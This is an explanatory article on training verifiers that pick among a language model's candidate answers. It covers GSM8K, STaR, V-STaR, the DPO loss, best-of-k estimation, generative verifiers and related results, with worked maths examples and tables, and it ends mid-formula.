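# Training verifiers on a model's own correct and incorrect solutions, and extending them to multi-turn tasks

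## What is a trained verifier, and how does it choose among answers?

A verifier is a model that scores another model's answer by how likely it is to be correct. People mostly use verifiers to choose among several answers to the same problem. A language model picks its words partly at random, so twenty runs on one problem give twenty different attempts, some right and some wrong. The verifier scores all twenty, and the system returns the one with the highest score. Some verifiers are ordinary language models instructed to check the work. A trained verifier has learned from examples. In one family of methods, researchers collect attempts from the model whose answers the verifier will later judge, mark each one right or wrong, and train the verifier on the marked attempts.

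*V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) includes a school maths problem in which Andy walks 50 metres from home to school, later walks back home and on to the market, and covers 140 metres in all. The task is to find the distance from home to the market. The model that writes the answers is the generator, and each attempt is a candidate solution. One candidate subtracts 100 metres for the trip to school and back and answers 40, which is right, so it gets the outcome label "correct". Another subtracts only 50, answers 90, and is labelled "incorrect". An outcome label depends only on the final answer, so a candidate that subtracts 100 because it mistakenly counts two walks to school is still labelled "correct".

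The generator answers Andy's problem in one turn. It reads the question, writes a solution and stops. A model fixing a software bug takes several turns, in which it opens a file, reads the contents, changes a line, runs the tests, reads the failures and tries again. A turn is one action or message by the model, followed by a reply from the environment or a user. A trajectory is the full record of the attempt, in order. A generator that acts in an environment like this is usually called an agent. Here the verifier scores a trajectory, and the outcome label comes from the end state, for instance from whether the tests pass.

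### Where the method came from

The recipe dates from October 2021 and a paper by Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. The team, at OpenAI, had collected 8,500 problems much like Andy's, each needing two to eight steps, in a dataset called GSM8K. The company's GPT-3 models did badly on them. One slip early in a solution ruined everything after it, and the model had no way to go back. So the team did this:

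1. Train the generator on the 7,500 training problems and their human-written solutions, for only two passes, because longer training made its attempts too alike.
2. Sample 100 solutions to each training problem and label each one by its final answer.
3. Train a second model, the verifier, to predict the label from the problem and the solution.
4. For a new problem, sample 100 solutions, score them all, and return the one with the highest score.

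There is no answer key at step 4. The verifier stands in for it.

A 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly beat a 175-billion-parameter model without one, a gain that OpenAI estimated was equivalent to making the model about thirty times larger. The verifier didn't help when the training set was small, apparently because it memorised the training answers and learned little about what good reasoning looks like. OpenAI reported that its best system scored 55% on a test where a small group of children aged nine to twelve scored 60%.

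Those scores are now out of date. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan et al., 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3-mini scored 94.4% on its first try at MATH-500, a set of much harder competition problems. The four steps are less dated, and *V-STaR* repeats a version of them with a better generator each round.

### The ceiling, the floor and the vote

How much could a verifier gain, at most? The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k candidates is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the standard way to estimate it. Draw n candidates for a problem, with n at least as large as k, and count the c correct ones. Then

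pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the chance that k candidates drawn from the pool are all wrong. Averaging over problems gives the final figure.

Pass@k is also the success rate of a perfect selector, one that picks a correct candidate whenever there is one. Best-of-k is the success rate when a real verifier picks, and pass@1 is the success rate of a random pick. A useful verifier therefore scores between pass@1 and pass@k. The difference between its score and pass@k is the share of problems where the generator produced a correct answer but the verifier picked a wrong one. Saad-Falcon and colleagues call this difference the generation-verification gap. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) similarly expresses the chance of success as the chance that a correct candidate exists, multiplied by the chance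 that the selector picks a correct one if it does. Drawing more candidates raises the first probability but doesn't raise the second, and can even lower it.

Majority voting is another way to choose among answers, and it needs no training. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled 40 solutions and kept the most common final answer. This method relies on correct solutions agreeing with each other more than wrong ones do. On GSM8K, it raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%. OpenAI had reached 55% with a trained verifier, but with a much smaller model.

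Voting needs answers that can match exactly, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. Two correct programs rarely match line for line, so Hosseini and colleagues rule out voting for code. Voting also fails when the generator makes the same mistake more often than it gets the problem right. In an example from *V-STaR*, 20 chickens each eat three cups of feed a day and have had 40 cups so far, and the task is to find how many cups are left for the last meal. The most common answer was 2, from dividing 40 by 20, but the verifier picked a solution that worked out the daily total of 60 and answered 20.

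*Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) takes problems with both right and wrong answers among 32 candidates and separates those where most candidates were correct from those where most were wrong. When most were correct, voting picked a correct one over 99% of the time, compared with 92.7% for the paper's verifier on GSM8K. When most were wrong, voting picked a correct one 38.8% of the time on Countdown, a number puzzle, and 19.3% of the time on GSM8K. Nearly all of a verifier's potential improvement over voting is therefore on problems where most candidates are wrong.

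The table compares the measures, in per cent. The last row comes from *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), which used multiple-choice questions about long videos.

| Generator and test | k | Pass@1 | Majority vote | Best selector shown | Pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex-S, short Python functions (Chen and colleagues) | 100 | 37.7 | – | 44.5 | 77.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MATH-500 (Saad-Falcon and colleagues) | 100 | 78.0 | 83.0 | 93.4 | 98.6 |
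| Llama 3.3 70B, GPQA Diamond science questions (Saad-Falcon and colleagues) | 100 | 42.9 | 47.4 | 72.1 | 81.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, Video-Holmes (*Selecting or Solving?*) | 8 | 55.6 | 58.9 | 62.0 | 78.8 |

The selectors differ a lot. The Codex-S selector picks the candidate that the generator itself gave the highest average probability per token. The Llama rows use a weighted combination of up to 33 verifiers. On MATH-500, a single top-ranked verifier got 78.2%, about the same as no selection and worse than the vote.

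Guessing can also inflate the pass@k column on multiple-choice tests. Video-Holmes questions have six options, so eight blind guesses would include the right one about 77% of the time. Some of the "correct" candidates counted in the 78.8% ceiling are therefore probably lucky guesses without sound reasoning, and it seems harsh to fault a verifier for not choosing them.

### Working out best-of-k

The obvious way to measure best-of-k is to draw k candidates, keep the one with the top score, check it, and repeat until the average settles. That takes a lot of sampling and still leaves noise. Hosseini and colleagues found a shortcut. Draw one larger pool of N candidates, sort it by verifier score with the highest first, and write aᵢ = 1 if the candidate at rank i is correct and 0 if it isn't. Now consider every possible way to draw k candidates from the pool. The candidate at rank i wins a draw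 only if the other k − 1 members all rank below it. There are N − i candidates below it, so it wins C(N − i, k − 1) draws, and

best-of-k = [ Σ C(N − i, k − 1) · aᵢ ] / C(N, k)

with the sum running from i = 1 to i = N − k + 1.

Take four candidates whose correctness, in order of score, is 1, 0, 1, 0, and let k be 2. The top candidate wins three draws, the next wins two and the third wins one. That gives (3·1 + 2·0 + 1·1) / 6, or 4/6. With numbers this small it's easy to list all the draws:

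| Ranks drawn | Rank kept | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | correct |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | correct |
| 1 and 4 | 1 | correct |
| 2 and 3 | 2 | wrong, though 3 was correct |
| 2 and 4 | 2 | wrong, with nothing correct to find |
| 3 and 4 | 3 | correct |

Pass@1 is 1/2, since two of the four candidates are correct. Pass@2 is 5/6, since only one of the six possible draws has no correct candidate. The verifier therefore gets half of the available improvement. It misses the other 1/6 on the draw of 2 and 3, where it ranked a wrong answer above a right one. No verifier could choose a correct answer from the draw of 2 and 4, because the generator got both wrong. If the verifier had ranked both wrong candidates on top (0, 0, 1, 1), best-of-2 would be 1/6, far worse than picking at random.

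The formula assumes that no two candidates have the same score, but in the illustration in *V-STaR*, a wrong candidate and a right one, out of ten, tie at 0.2. With k = 4, the formula gives 68.1% if the wrong one is listed first and 71.0% if the right one is. When a verifier only outputs "yes" or "no", many candidates tie, and the order of the list could matter much more. Giving every tied candidate the average correctness of its group solves this problem and is equivalent to breaking ties at random. Iyengar's formula for top-score selection treats ties this way.

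### Judging without being able to solve

Cobbe and colleagues usually started the verifier as a copy of the generator, at the same size. It may seem odd that this verifier can identify correct solutions to problems the generator can't solve reliably.

Part of the answer is that checking can be much easier than solving. Adding up the walk is enough to reject 90 metres for Andy's market, because 50 + 50 + 90 is 190 and the total given in the problem is 140. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) give an extreme case. They trained a small model on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. These are easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, hard to find in general. On new networks the model ranked a valid route above an invalid one 99.3% of the time, but none of the routes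 it produced were valid. They also proved that a model of this type, which scores a text by how much more probable training has made it, can separate right answers from wrong ones while its chance of writing a right answer grows by no more than a fixed factor. Similarly, as training went on, the *V-STaR* verifier got worse at solving GSM8K problems while best-of-64 accuracy went up.

The labels also help. A trained verifier is trained on thousands of this generator's attempts, labelled by whether they reached the right answer, and the generator's own confidence doesn't contain that information. The verifier can learn to recognise the generator's typical mistakes without redoing the maths. Cobbe and colleagues suspected that their verifiers often did this, because even a verifier much smaller than the generator worked well.

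Even an untrained verifier, choosing among a generator's answers, can score higher than either model working alone. In *Selecting or Solving?*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered 54.1% of the Video-Holmes questions correctly by itself, slightly less than the generator's 55.6%. Choosing among the generator's eight candidates, it reached 62.0%. In the same experiment, a much weaker model, Phi-3.5-V, rose from 32.5% alone to 51.8% when it chose among candidates, but a random candidate would have scored 55.6%. A verifier's score should therefore be compared with those of the generator and the vote, rather than only with what the verifier scores alone.

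Whether checking an answer is easier than producing one also depends on the task. It is easy to write down two networks with different structures by giving one an extra line, but nobody knows a fast way to tell whether any two given networks differ in structure. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) uses this example to show that when a problem has many correct answers, producing one can be easier than judging an arbitrary one. Checking may not be easier for factual questions either, since checking a date mostly means knowing it. *The Future of Facts* (2026) found that models recognise facts better than they produce them, but only within a certain range of exposure to the fact in training. Earlier work with a different model found no such advantage.

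A verifier may also share the solver's mistakes. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared 37 models on nine benchmarks and found that models gained least from checking their own answers and most from a checker of a different family. Checking helped most in maths and logic. Stronger solvers were more likely to approve wrong answers from themselves or closely related models. *Verification Mirage* (2026) found the same bias on medical image questions, even after accounting for the fact that some models approve more answers overall and some errors are more convincing to all models. Switching to a different checker has limited benefit, though. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500 were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Lu and colleagues used off-the-shelf models with no training on labelled attempts, so their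 experiments can't show whether such training helps. It ought to, because the labels mark the model's confident mistakes as wrong.

Better generators make verification harder. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that verifiers caught fewer of the errors that stronger generators made, and that they rejected more correct solutions on harder problems. *Hard2Verify* (2025) found that, on very difficult maths, models judged a larger share of the steps in their own solutions correctly than they had written correctly. This result is more hopeful, but it sets a low standard, because a verifier that approved every step would be right about all the correct ones and so match the generator's score without catching any errors.

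## How is a verifier trained on a model's own right and wrong solutions?

V-STaR ("Verification for Self-Taught Reasoners") adds a verifier to an older method that trains a model on its own correct solutions and discards the wrong ones.

### Training on correct solutions alone

Language models answer better when they write out their reasoning first, but few datasets include written reasoning, and paying people to write it is expensive. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had the model write its own. They showed GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, a few worked examples and had it reason through the training questions. They kept the reasoning that ended in the right answer, fine-tuned the original model on it, and repeated the process, using the fine-tuned model to write the new reasoning.

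A question that the model gets wrong adds nothing to the training data, so the gains stop once the model can't solve any new questions. The remedy was to mark the right answer in the prompt and have the model write reasoning that led to it. In one example, the question is where you put your grapes just before checking out, and "grocery cart" is marked as correct. With this addition, GPT-J reached 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test about everyday life, against 73.0% for a fine-tuned model thirty times its size. The hint lets the model train on questions it failed, but the method still discards its incorrect solutions.

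In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) used a single round with many more samples, which they called rejection-sampling fine-tuning. They sampled 100 solutions to each GSM8K training problem, dropped those with a wrong answer or a wrong calculation, and kept one solution for each distinct list of equations. The accuracy of Meta's LLaMA-7B rose from 35.9% to 41.7%. On average, about 53 of its 100 solutions to a problem were correct, so almost half were discarded as wrong, and only about five of the correct ones were distinct. LLaMA-33B produced nearly 89 correct solutions per problem, but fewer than three were distinct, and its accuracy did not improve.

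### Three rounds of sampling

Hosseini and colleagues kept the wrong solutions and used them to train a verifier. Their procedure for maths goes like this:

1. Fine-tune a pretrained model on the training problems and their human-written solutions. This gives the first generator.
2. Sample 16 solutions to each training problem.
3. Label each solution by its final answer.
4. Add the correct solutions to the generator's training data, and add all of them, with their labels, to the verifier's.
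5. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the pretrained model on the enlarged generator data. This is the next generator.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until there have been three rounds.
7. Pair correct solutions with incorrect ones to the same problem, and train the verifier on the pairs with DPO.

For code, the labels come from running test cases, and the first batch of solutions comes from a pretrained model with three examples in its prompt.

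The verifier is trained only at the last step, starting from a copy of the first generator and using solutions from all three rounds. The generator is retrained from the pretrained model each round, as in STaR. *AdaSTaR* (2025) calls this "resetting" and contrasts it with methods that keep fine-tuning the previous round's model.

On GSM8K, sampling 16 solutions per problem in each of three rounds produces about 359,000 labelled solutions. The number of possible pairs of a correct and an incorrect solution is much larger, since a problem with 20 correct and 28 incorrect solutions allows 560 pairs. Problems that the generator always solves have no incorrect solutions to pair, but problems it never solves can still be used because the human-written solutions also count as correct.

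### The DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, designed DPO for training models on human choices between two replies. The usual method first trains a separate model to score replies, then trains the language model to earn high scores without moving too far from a reference model, normally its own starting point. A number β sets how strongly the reference holds it back. Rafailov and colleagues used the fact that the best possible model for this goal has an exact formula:

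π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here x is the problem, y is a solution, r is the reward, and π and π_ref are the probabilities that the trained model and the reference model give to the solution. Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. It is a sum over every possible text, which makes it impractical to compute. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

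Two solutions to the same problem share the same Z(x), so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. That leaves only probabilities that a language model can compute. In V-STaR, the trained model is the verifier V, the reference is the first generator G, and the preferred text is always a correct solution, y⁺, paired with an incorrect one, y⁻:

r̂(x, y) = β log [V(y|x) / G(y|x)]

loss = −log σ( r̂(x, y⁺) − r̂(x, y⁻) )

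where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), and training minimises the average loss over all pairs. The difference inside the brackets is the margin. It is positive when training has raised the probability of the correct solution more, relative to the reference, than that of the incorrect one.

*Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) uses β = 0.1 for verifiers of this type, and so does this example. A solution's log-likelihood is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so it is negative, and values closer to zero mean the solution is more probable. If a correct solution has a log-likelihood of −40 under the verifier and −42 under the reference, its implicit reward r̂ is 0.1 × (−40 + 42) = 0.2. If an incorrect solution has −45 under the verifier and −43 under the reference, its reward is −0.2. The margin between the two rewards is 0.4, σ(0.4) is about 0.599, and the loss is about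 0.513.

The table compares this pair with three other cases. The reference gives −42 to the correct solution and −43 to the incorrect one throughout.

| Case | Verifier, correct | Verifier, incorrect | Margin | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −42 | −43 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| The pair above | −40 | −45 | 0.4 | 0.513 | 0.40 |
| Pair in the wrong order | −44 | −41 | −0.4 | 0.913 | 0.60 |
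| Both less probable | −50 | −55 | 0.4 | 0.513 | 0.40 |

The weight, σ(−margin), scales each pair's effect on the verifier's parameters and is largest for pairs in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weight could make the model degenerate. The last row has the same loss as the second, although the correct solution has become about 3,000 times less probable than it was under the reference. The losses match because the DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two solutions, not on how probable they are overall.

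### Ranking without the reference

Training compares ratios, but at test time Hosseini and colleagues drop the reference model and rank the candidates by V(y|x) alone. The two rankings can disagree. Suppose another wrong solution is short and conventional, with a log-likelihood of −38 under the verifier and −36 under the reference. Training has made it less probable, so its implicit reward is −0.2, below the correct solution's 0.2. But its log-likelihood under the verifier is higher than the correct solution's −40, so ranking by raw likelihood picks the wrong solution. Raw likelihood also tends to favour short solutions, because each extra token can only lower the total.

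The derivation doesn't justify dropping the reference, but doing so seems to work for maths. Zhang and colleagues tried both scores and got better selections from the raw likelihood. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, trained maths verifiers from Llama 3.1 and lost little or no accuracy without the reference. But *RewardBench* (2024) and *RM-Bench* (2024), which test how well models rank replies to a wider range of requests, report clear drops without the reference.

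One possible explanation is that the generator's probabilities already carry some information about correctness in maths and code, as they did for Codex-S, and dividing by the reference removes that information. For chat replies, the probabilities may reflect length and style more than correctness, in which case dividing them out would help.

### The results, and what they compare

Hosseini and colleagues used LLaMA2 for maths and CodeLLaMA for code, at 7 and 13 billion parameters. They trained on GSM8K and on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. Nearly every run in their comparison had the same budget of 48 sampled solutions per training problem:

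| Run | Generator's training data | Verifier's training data | Score reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning (no sampling) | Human solutions | No verifier | Pass@1 |
| Rejection sampling | Human solutions and correct ones from one round of 48 | No verifier | Pass@1 |
| STaR with more samples | Human solutions and correct ones from three rounds of 16 | No verifier | Pass@1 |
| Verifier only | Human solutions | One round of 48 | Best-of-64 |
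| One-round V-STaR | Human solutions and correct ones from one round of 48 | One round of 48 | Best-of-64 |
| V-STaR | Human solutions and correct ones from three rounds of 16 | Three rounds of 16 | Best-of-64 |

V-STaR beat the STaR and verifier-only runs by 6 to 17 percentage points in maths and 4 to 12 in code. Part of the gain over STaR comes from extra sampling, because the STaR run gets one attempt at each test problem while V-STaR gets 64 and picks one. The verifier-only and one-round runs also choose among 64 candidates, so they are a fairer test of the method, and V-STaR beat both.

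The 7B version also outscored LLaMA2 70B, which gets 56.8% on GSM8K when its prompt includes eight worked examples. Sampling 64 answers from a 7B model takes roughly six times the computation of one answer from a 70B model, not counting the verifier. But best-of-k accuracy levelled off from about k = 16, where sampling takes only about 1.6 times the computation of the larger model's single answer.

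With a pool of 1,000 candidates per problem, V-STaR far outperformed majority voting up to k = 64, and its lead shrank slightly beyond that. Weighting the votes by verifier score gave no further gain. Zhang and colleagues also found that this weighting had almost no benefit on GSM8K, where their verifier had already reached 93.4% with solutions from Gemini 1.0 Pro. It did help on the harder MATH problems.

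For the transfer tests, the team ran the generators and verifiers trained on GSM8K on MATH problems, and those trained on MBPP on HumanEval, the Python test from the Codex paper. All methods scored lower on these tests, but V-STaR still scored highest. On HumanEval, the 7B version came close to the 48% that CodeLLaMA 34B gets without examples in the prompt. The MATH result covers only 150 problems, all from the easiest of five levels and with plain numbers as answers. With so few problems, the standard error on a score near 50% is about four points, and easy competition problems aren't very far from GSM8K.

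LLaMA2 came out in July 2023 and better models have since replaced it, so the absolute scores matter little now. The comparisons between runs are more likely to still hold, and later work has tested several of them.

### Why three rounds beat one

The one-round and three-round versions use the same number of samples, so the quantity of data can't explain the difference. Hosseini and colleagues attribute the difference to better data. A generator trained only on the human solutions makes many crude mistakes. For example, it might often forget Andy's walk home from school. After training on its own correct solutions, it makes that mistake less often, and its remaining errors look more like correct work. A verifier that has seen only the crude errors could learn to spot them by superficial signs. The later rounds supply wrong solutions that can't be spotted that way.

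A second possible reason is that solutions from the third round are closer to on-policy than those from the first, meaning they more closely resemble the output of the final generator, which the verifier judges at test time. They aren't fully on-policy, because the previous generator produced them and the final generator was then trained on that batch. The experiments don't separate this effect from that of harder mistakes.

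On MBPP, using a verifier from a later round helped more than using a generator from a later round. Most of the improvement came by the third round, and a fourth added only 0.3 points.

The closest later test of whether extra rounds help more than extra data used a generator rather than a verifier. Pang, Yuan and colleagues, in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, trained Llama-2-70B-Chat on pairs of its own correct and incorrect GSM8K solutions. One round gave 73.1% accuracy, one round with twice as many pairs gave 74.8%, and two rounds gave 78.0%. The third and fourth rounds reached 81.1% and 81.6%, so here too the gains soon became small. For those last two rounds, the team made sampling more random, hoping to still get enough wrong solutions. Any such loop has this problem, because a generator that improves on a fixed set of problems makes fewer mistakes for the next round to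 learn from.

### Was DPO the right choice?

Cobbe and colleagues trained their verifier as a classifier, which outputs a score directly, together with a language-modelling loss. Hosseini and colleagues trained a verifier in this style on the same data as one-round V-STaR and concluded that DPO was more effective. On GSM8K, the classifier-style verifier did not make good use of more than four candidates, and on MBPP it fell behind the DPO verifier beyond 16 candidates.

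That conclusion hasn't held up well. Because computing power was limited, the team trained both verifiers with LoRA, which freezes the model and trains a small set of added weights. This restriction may have hurt the classifier more. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang and colleagues tuned both kinds of verifier over a range of settings. Their own simplest verifier, which answers "Yes" or "No" to whether a solution is correct, clearly beat the DPO verifiers but only matched or slightly beat the classifiers. DPO therefore did worse than classification, the reverse of the V-STaR result. Unfamiliarity with DPO verifiers is an unlikely explanation, because Hosseini, who also worked on V-STaR, was responsible for the DPO and classifier baselines.

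Razin and colleagues offer a reason why DPO-style scores might be fragile. Their analysis shows that raising the probability of one text can leave unchanged, or even lower, the probability of another with the same meaning but different words. They also trained two kinds of scorer on the same pairs of maths solutions, one using the likelihood ratio and the other outputting a score directly. On held-out pairs from the same dataset, both were right about 97% of the time. On maths pairs from another benchmark, where the text looked different, the direct scorer was right 98.8% of the time and the likelihood ratio 51.5%, barely above chance. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, had also found that DPO's implicit reward fits its training data about as well as a direct scorer but generalises less well.

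This weakness would hardly show in V-STaR, whose verifier judges solutions in the style of the ones it trained on. Some evidence also favours DPO. In *RM-Bench*, DPO models outranked classifiers trained on the same preference data, as long as the reference model was available. Work on maths verifiers by Yuan, Li and colleagues offers partial support for V-STaR with a newer model. They sampled eight solutions to each of 33,000 problems from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, labelled them by outcome, and trained the same model on them. The DPO version was one of several that beat existing open verifiers at choosing answers on MATH-500. The experiment used a single round, so it doesn't test whether repeating the process helps.

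### A verifier that forgets how to solve

During training, the V-STaR verifier got better at judging solutions but worse at writing them. Hosseini and colleagues tried three values of β, and with each one the verifier's solution writing began to decline after a small number of updates. Best-of-64 accuracy rose sharply within 2,000 updates.

The last row of the loss table suggests why. The DPO loss can decrease even when both solutions become less probable, as long as the incorrect one's probability falls further. When Pang and colleagues trained generators with plain DPO, the probability of the correct solutions did fall. They added a loss term that rewards high probability for the correct solution. With the same pairs, GSM8K accuracy after one round was 73.1% with the term and 61.8% without it. Losing the ability to write solutions does not harm a verifier as long as a separate generator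 writes them, as in V-STaR.

Keeping two models requires more memory and a second round of training, and some later methods combine them again. In *Putting the Value Back in RL*, Sareen, Moss and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to reward a model for each correct answer, and trained the same model to judge the solutions it was already generating. They report a gain of over 20% on MATH when the model samples many solutions in parallel and judges them. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), the model is also rewarded when its verdict on its own solution matches the outcome label. These models give their verdict in words after reading the solution, whereas a DPO verifier's score is the probability that it would write that solution, so any change to its judgement also changes what it would write.

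### Should the verifier help train the generator?

In V-STaR, the generator never benefits from the verifier during training. Hosseini and colleagues tested a variant on MBPP in which it does. They sampled 64 programs per problem, kept the eight correct ones that a verifier scored highest, and added up to eight incorrect ones. After three rounds, pass@1 was 46.3% and best-of-64 was 53.2%, which they did not consider a substantial gain over the simpler method. They tested only one task and one way of sampling.

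The verifier may have had little basis for choosing among these programs, because all of them had already passed the tests and it had learned only to separate passing programs from failing ones. Its training labels did not indicate which of two correct programs was better.

A filter can help more if it adds information that the labels lack. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) describes a solution that reaches the right answer, 45, despite containing the line "9 × 5 = 50". A filter that checks only the final answer keeps this solution, and the generator then trains on the false step. The paper's method recomputes every step with algebra software and rejects solutions with such errors. The paper credits this check with keeping accuracy rising from round to round. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning already checked calculations, but V-STaR does not,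 so solutions that reach the right answer through faulty steps enter the training data of both its models.

A verifier can also give written feedback, explaining what is wrong with a solution. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, trained such a verifier, working with maths problems that Qwen3-8B solved less than a fifth of the time. They gave a copy of the model the reference solution, which makes errors much easier to find, and taught the verifier to produce the same feedback without seeing the reference. They then used the verifier while training the generator, which wrote a solution, received feedback, revised its work, and earned a reward if the final answer was right.

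The generator had already stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning. Training with feedback raised its pass@1, measured without a verifier at test time, from 36.7% to 47.7% on problems that Qwen3-8B sometimes solved, and from 10.7% to 14.7% on problems it had never solved in 32 attempts. The same amount of extra ordinary training gave no gain. The gain from feedback is much larger than that from V-STaR's filter, but the trained verifier accounts for only part of it. When the generator criticised its own work during training, average pass@1 across the two groups rose from 23.7% to 29.8%, compared with 31.2% with the trained verifier. The verifier's training made more difference when feedback was also available at test time. After 20 rounds of revision, the generator that had trained with the verifier and still had its help reached 43.3%, compared with 39.4% for the one that criticised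 itself.

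## What form should the verifier and its training objective take?

The V-STaR verifier scores a solution by the probability that it would generate that solution itself. Most trained verifiers instead output a number directly or answer a question about the solution in words. All three designs can learn from the same labelled solutions, but they differ in how much compute they need and in whether extra computing time improves their judgement.

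### Four ways to produce a score

The oldest design is a classifier. The network reads the problem x and the solution y and outputs one number, z, and the score is r = σ(z), which lies between 0 and 1. Training minimises

loss = −log r(x, y⁺) − log(1 − r(x, y⁻))

averaged over correct solutions y⁺ and incorrect ones y⁻. A correct solution with a score of 0.9 adds 0.105 to the loss, and one with a score of 0.1 adds 2.303, so confident mistakes cost the most. Cobbe and colleagues added the language-modelling loss to this one, so the same network also kept learning to predict the text of solutions.

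A preference-trained verifier, such as the one in V-STaR, learns from pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem. With DPO, its score comes from the likelihood it assigns to a solution, while in other versions an added output layer produces the score. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores in a pair, so the verifier can rank the candidates for one problem, but its scores don't show whether the top-ranked one is likely to be correct.

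The third design puts the problem and the solution into a prompt, asks whether the solution is correct, and fine-tunes the model to answer YES or NO. Before a language model picks a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. If l_yes and l_no are the logits of the two answers, then

score = exp(l_yes) / (exp(l_yes) + exp(l_no))

This equals σ(l_yes − l_no), the probability of YES given that the answer is YES or NO. Zhang and colleagues instead used the plain probability of "Yes" among all tokens. The two nearly agree after fine-tuning, because the model has learned to write only YES or NO, but they can disagree for an untrained model. Suppose such a model gives YES 30% and NO 10% for one solution, and 40% each for another. The plain probability ranks the second solution higher (0.40 against 0.30), while the conditional probability ranks the first higher (0.75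 against 0.50).

In the fourth design, the model writes out its checking, v, before it answers. It can do this K times for the same solution, and the score is the average:

score = (1/K) Σ p(Yes | x, y, vₖ)

| Design | Training data | Cost of scoring one solution | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Labelled solutions | One reading | Gives no reasons |
| Preference-trained | Correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem, in pairs | One reading, or two with a reference model | Scores have no fixed scale |
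| YES/NO | Labelled solutions | One reading and one written token | Gives no reasons |
| Written checking | Labelled solutions, and usually example checks | K written checks, each often longer than the solution | Expensive |

### What written checking adds, and what it costs

Zhang and colleagues called their generative verifiers GenRM. In one GSM8K problem, Tim cancels a $60 cable package and subscribes to Netflix for $10 and to two other services that cost $10 each, less 20%. The candidate solution includes the cost of only one of those two services. A classifier scored this solution 0.999. The version of GenRM that writes out its checks calculated that the two services cost $16 and gave the solution an average score of 0.0015.

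Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote both the solutions and the example checks used to train the verifier. Keeping only checks with the right verdict doesn't ensure good training data, because a guessed verdict is right half the time. The team therefore showed Gemini a reference solution while it wrote the checks, then left the reference out when training the verifier. In 2024, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 verifier using 32 checks per solution raised the share of GSM8K problems solved from 73% to 93.4%. o3-mini has since scored above 93.4% on the much harder MATH-500 in a single attempt.

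Much of the gain came from having any trained verifier at all. Zhang and colleagues also tested verifiers trained on school maths on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, with these results in per cent:

| MMLU subject | Pass@1 | Classifier | Written checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1 | 90.6 | 91.1 |
| High-school mathematics | 52.2 | 74.8 | 76.1 |
| College mathematics | 47.6 | 53.0 | 56.1 |
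| Abstract algebra | 37.9 | 50.0 | 53.5 |

Writing out the check gained 0.5 to 3.5 points more than the classifier did, but it required writing 32 checks per candidate.

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, included that cost. The team, which shared two members with GenRM, measured the computation for S solutions with V checks each as

C = S(1 + λV)

where λ is the length of a check relative to a solution. Their fine-tuned verifier had λ = 2, so a candidate with 32 checks cost as much as 65 unchecked ones. On MATH problems with Llama 3.1 8B, majority voting did better at small budgets. The verifier needed eight times as much computation to match it, and 128 times as much to beat voting's best result by 3.8%. The test used only 128 problems, so that is about five problems. The gain was largest on the hardest problems. Where voting is possible, this is a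 weak case for written checks, but programs and agent trajectories rarely allow a vote.

Fine-tuning clearly helped verifiers built on the models of 2024. Singhi and colleagues found that a fine-tuned verifier consistently beat the same kind of model when it was only prompted, and needed much less computation to reach the same accuracy. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that fine-tuned Gemma models beat a prompted Gemini 1.0 Pro.

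### Training the written feedback

*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* describes a shift in how researchers train verifiers that write out their checks, from imitating example checks to DPO and then to reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the verifier writes its own checks and earns a reward when its verdict matches the outcome label, so training needs only the labelled solutions from the V-STaR recipe, without example checks. But the reward doesn't depend on the reasoning, so a verifier that rejects a wrong solution because of an imaginary error still earns full reward.

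The method of Wu and Raghunathan, Self-Trained Verification, trains the feedback as well as the verdict. Its loss is

loss = D( V(·|x, y) ‖ V\*(·|x, y, y\*) ) + λ · L_RL

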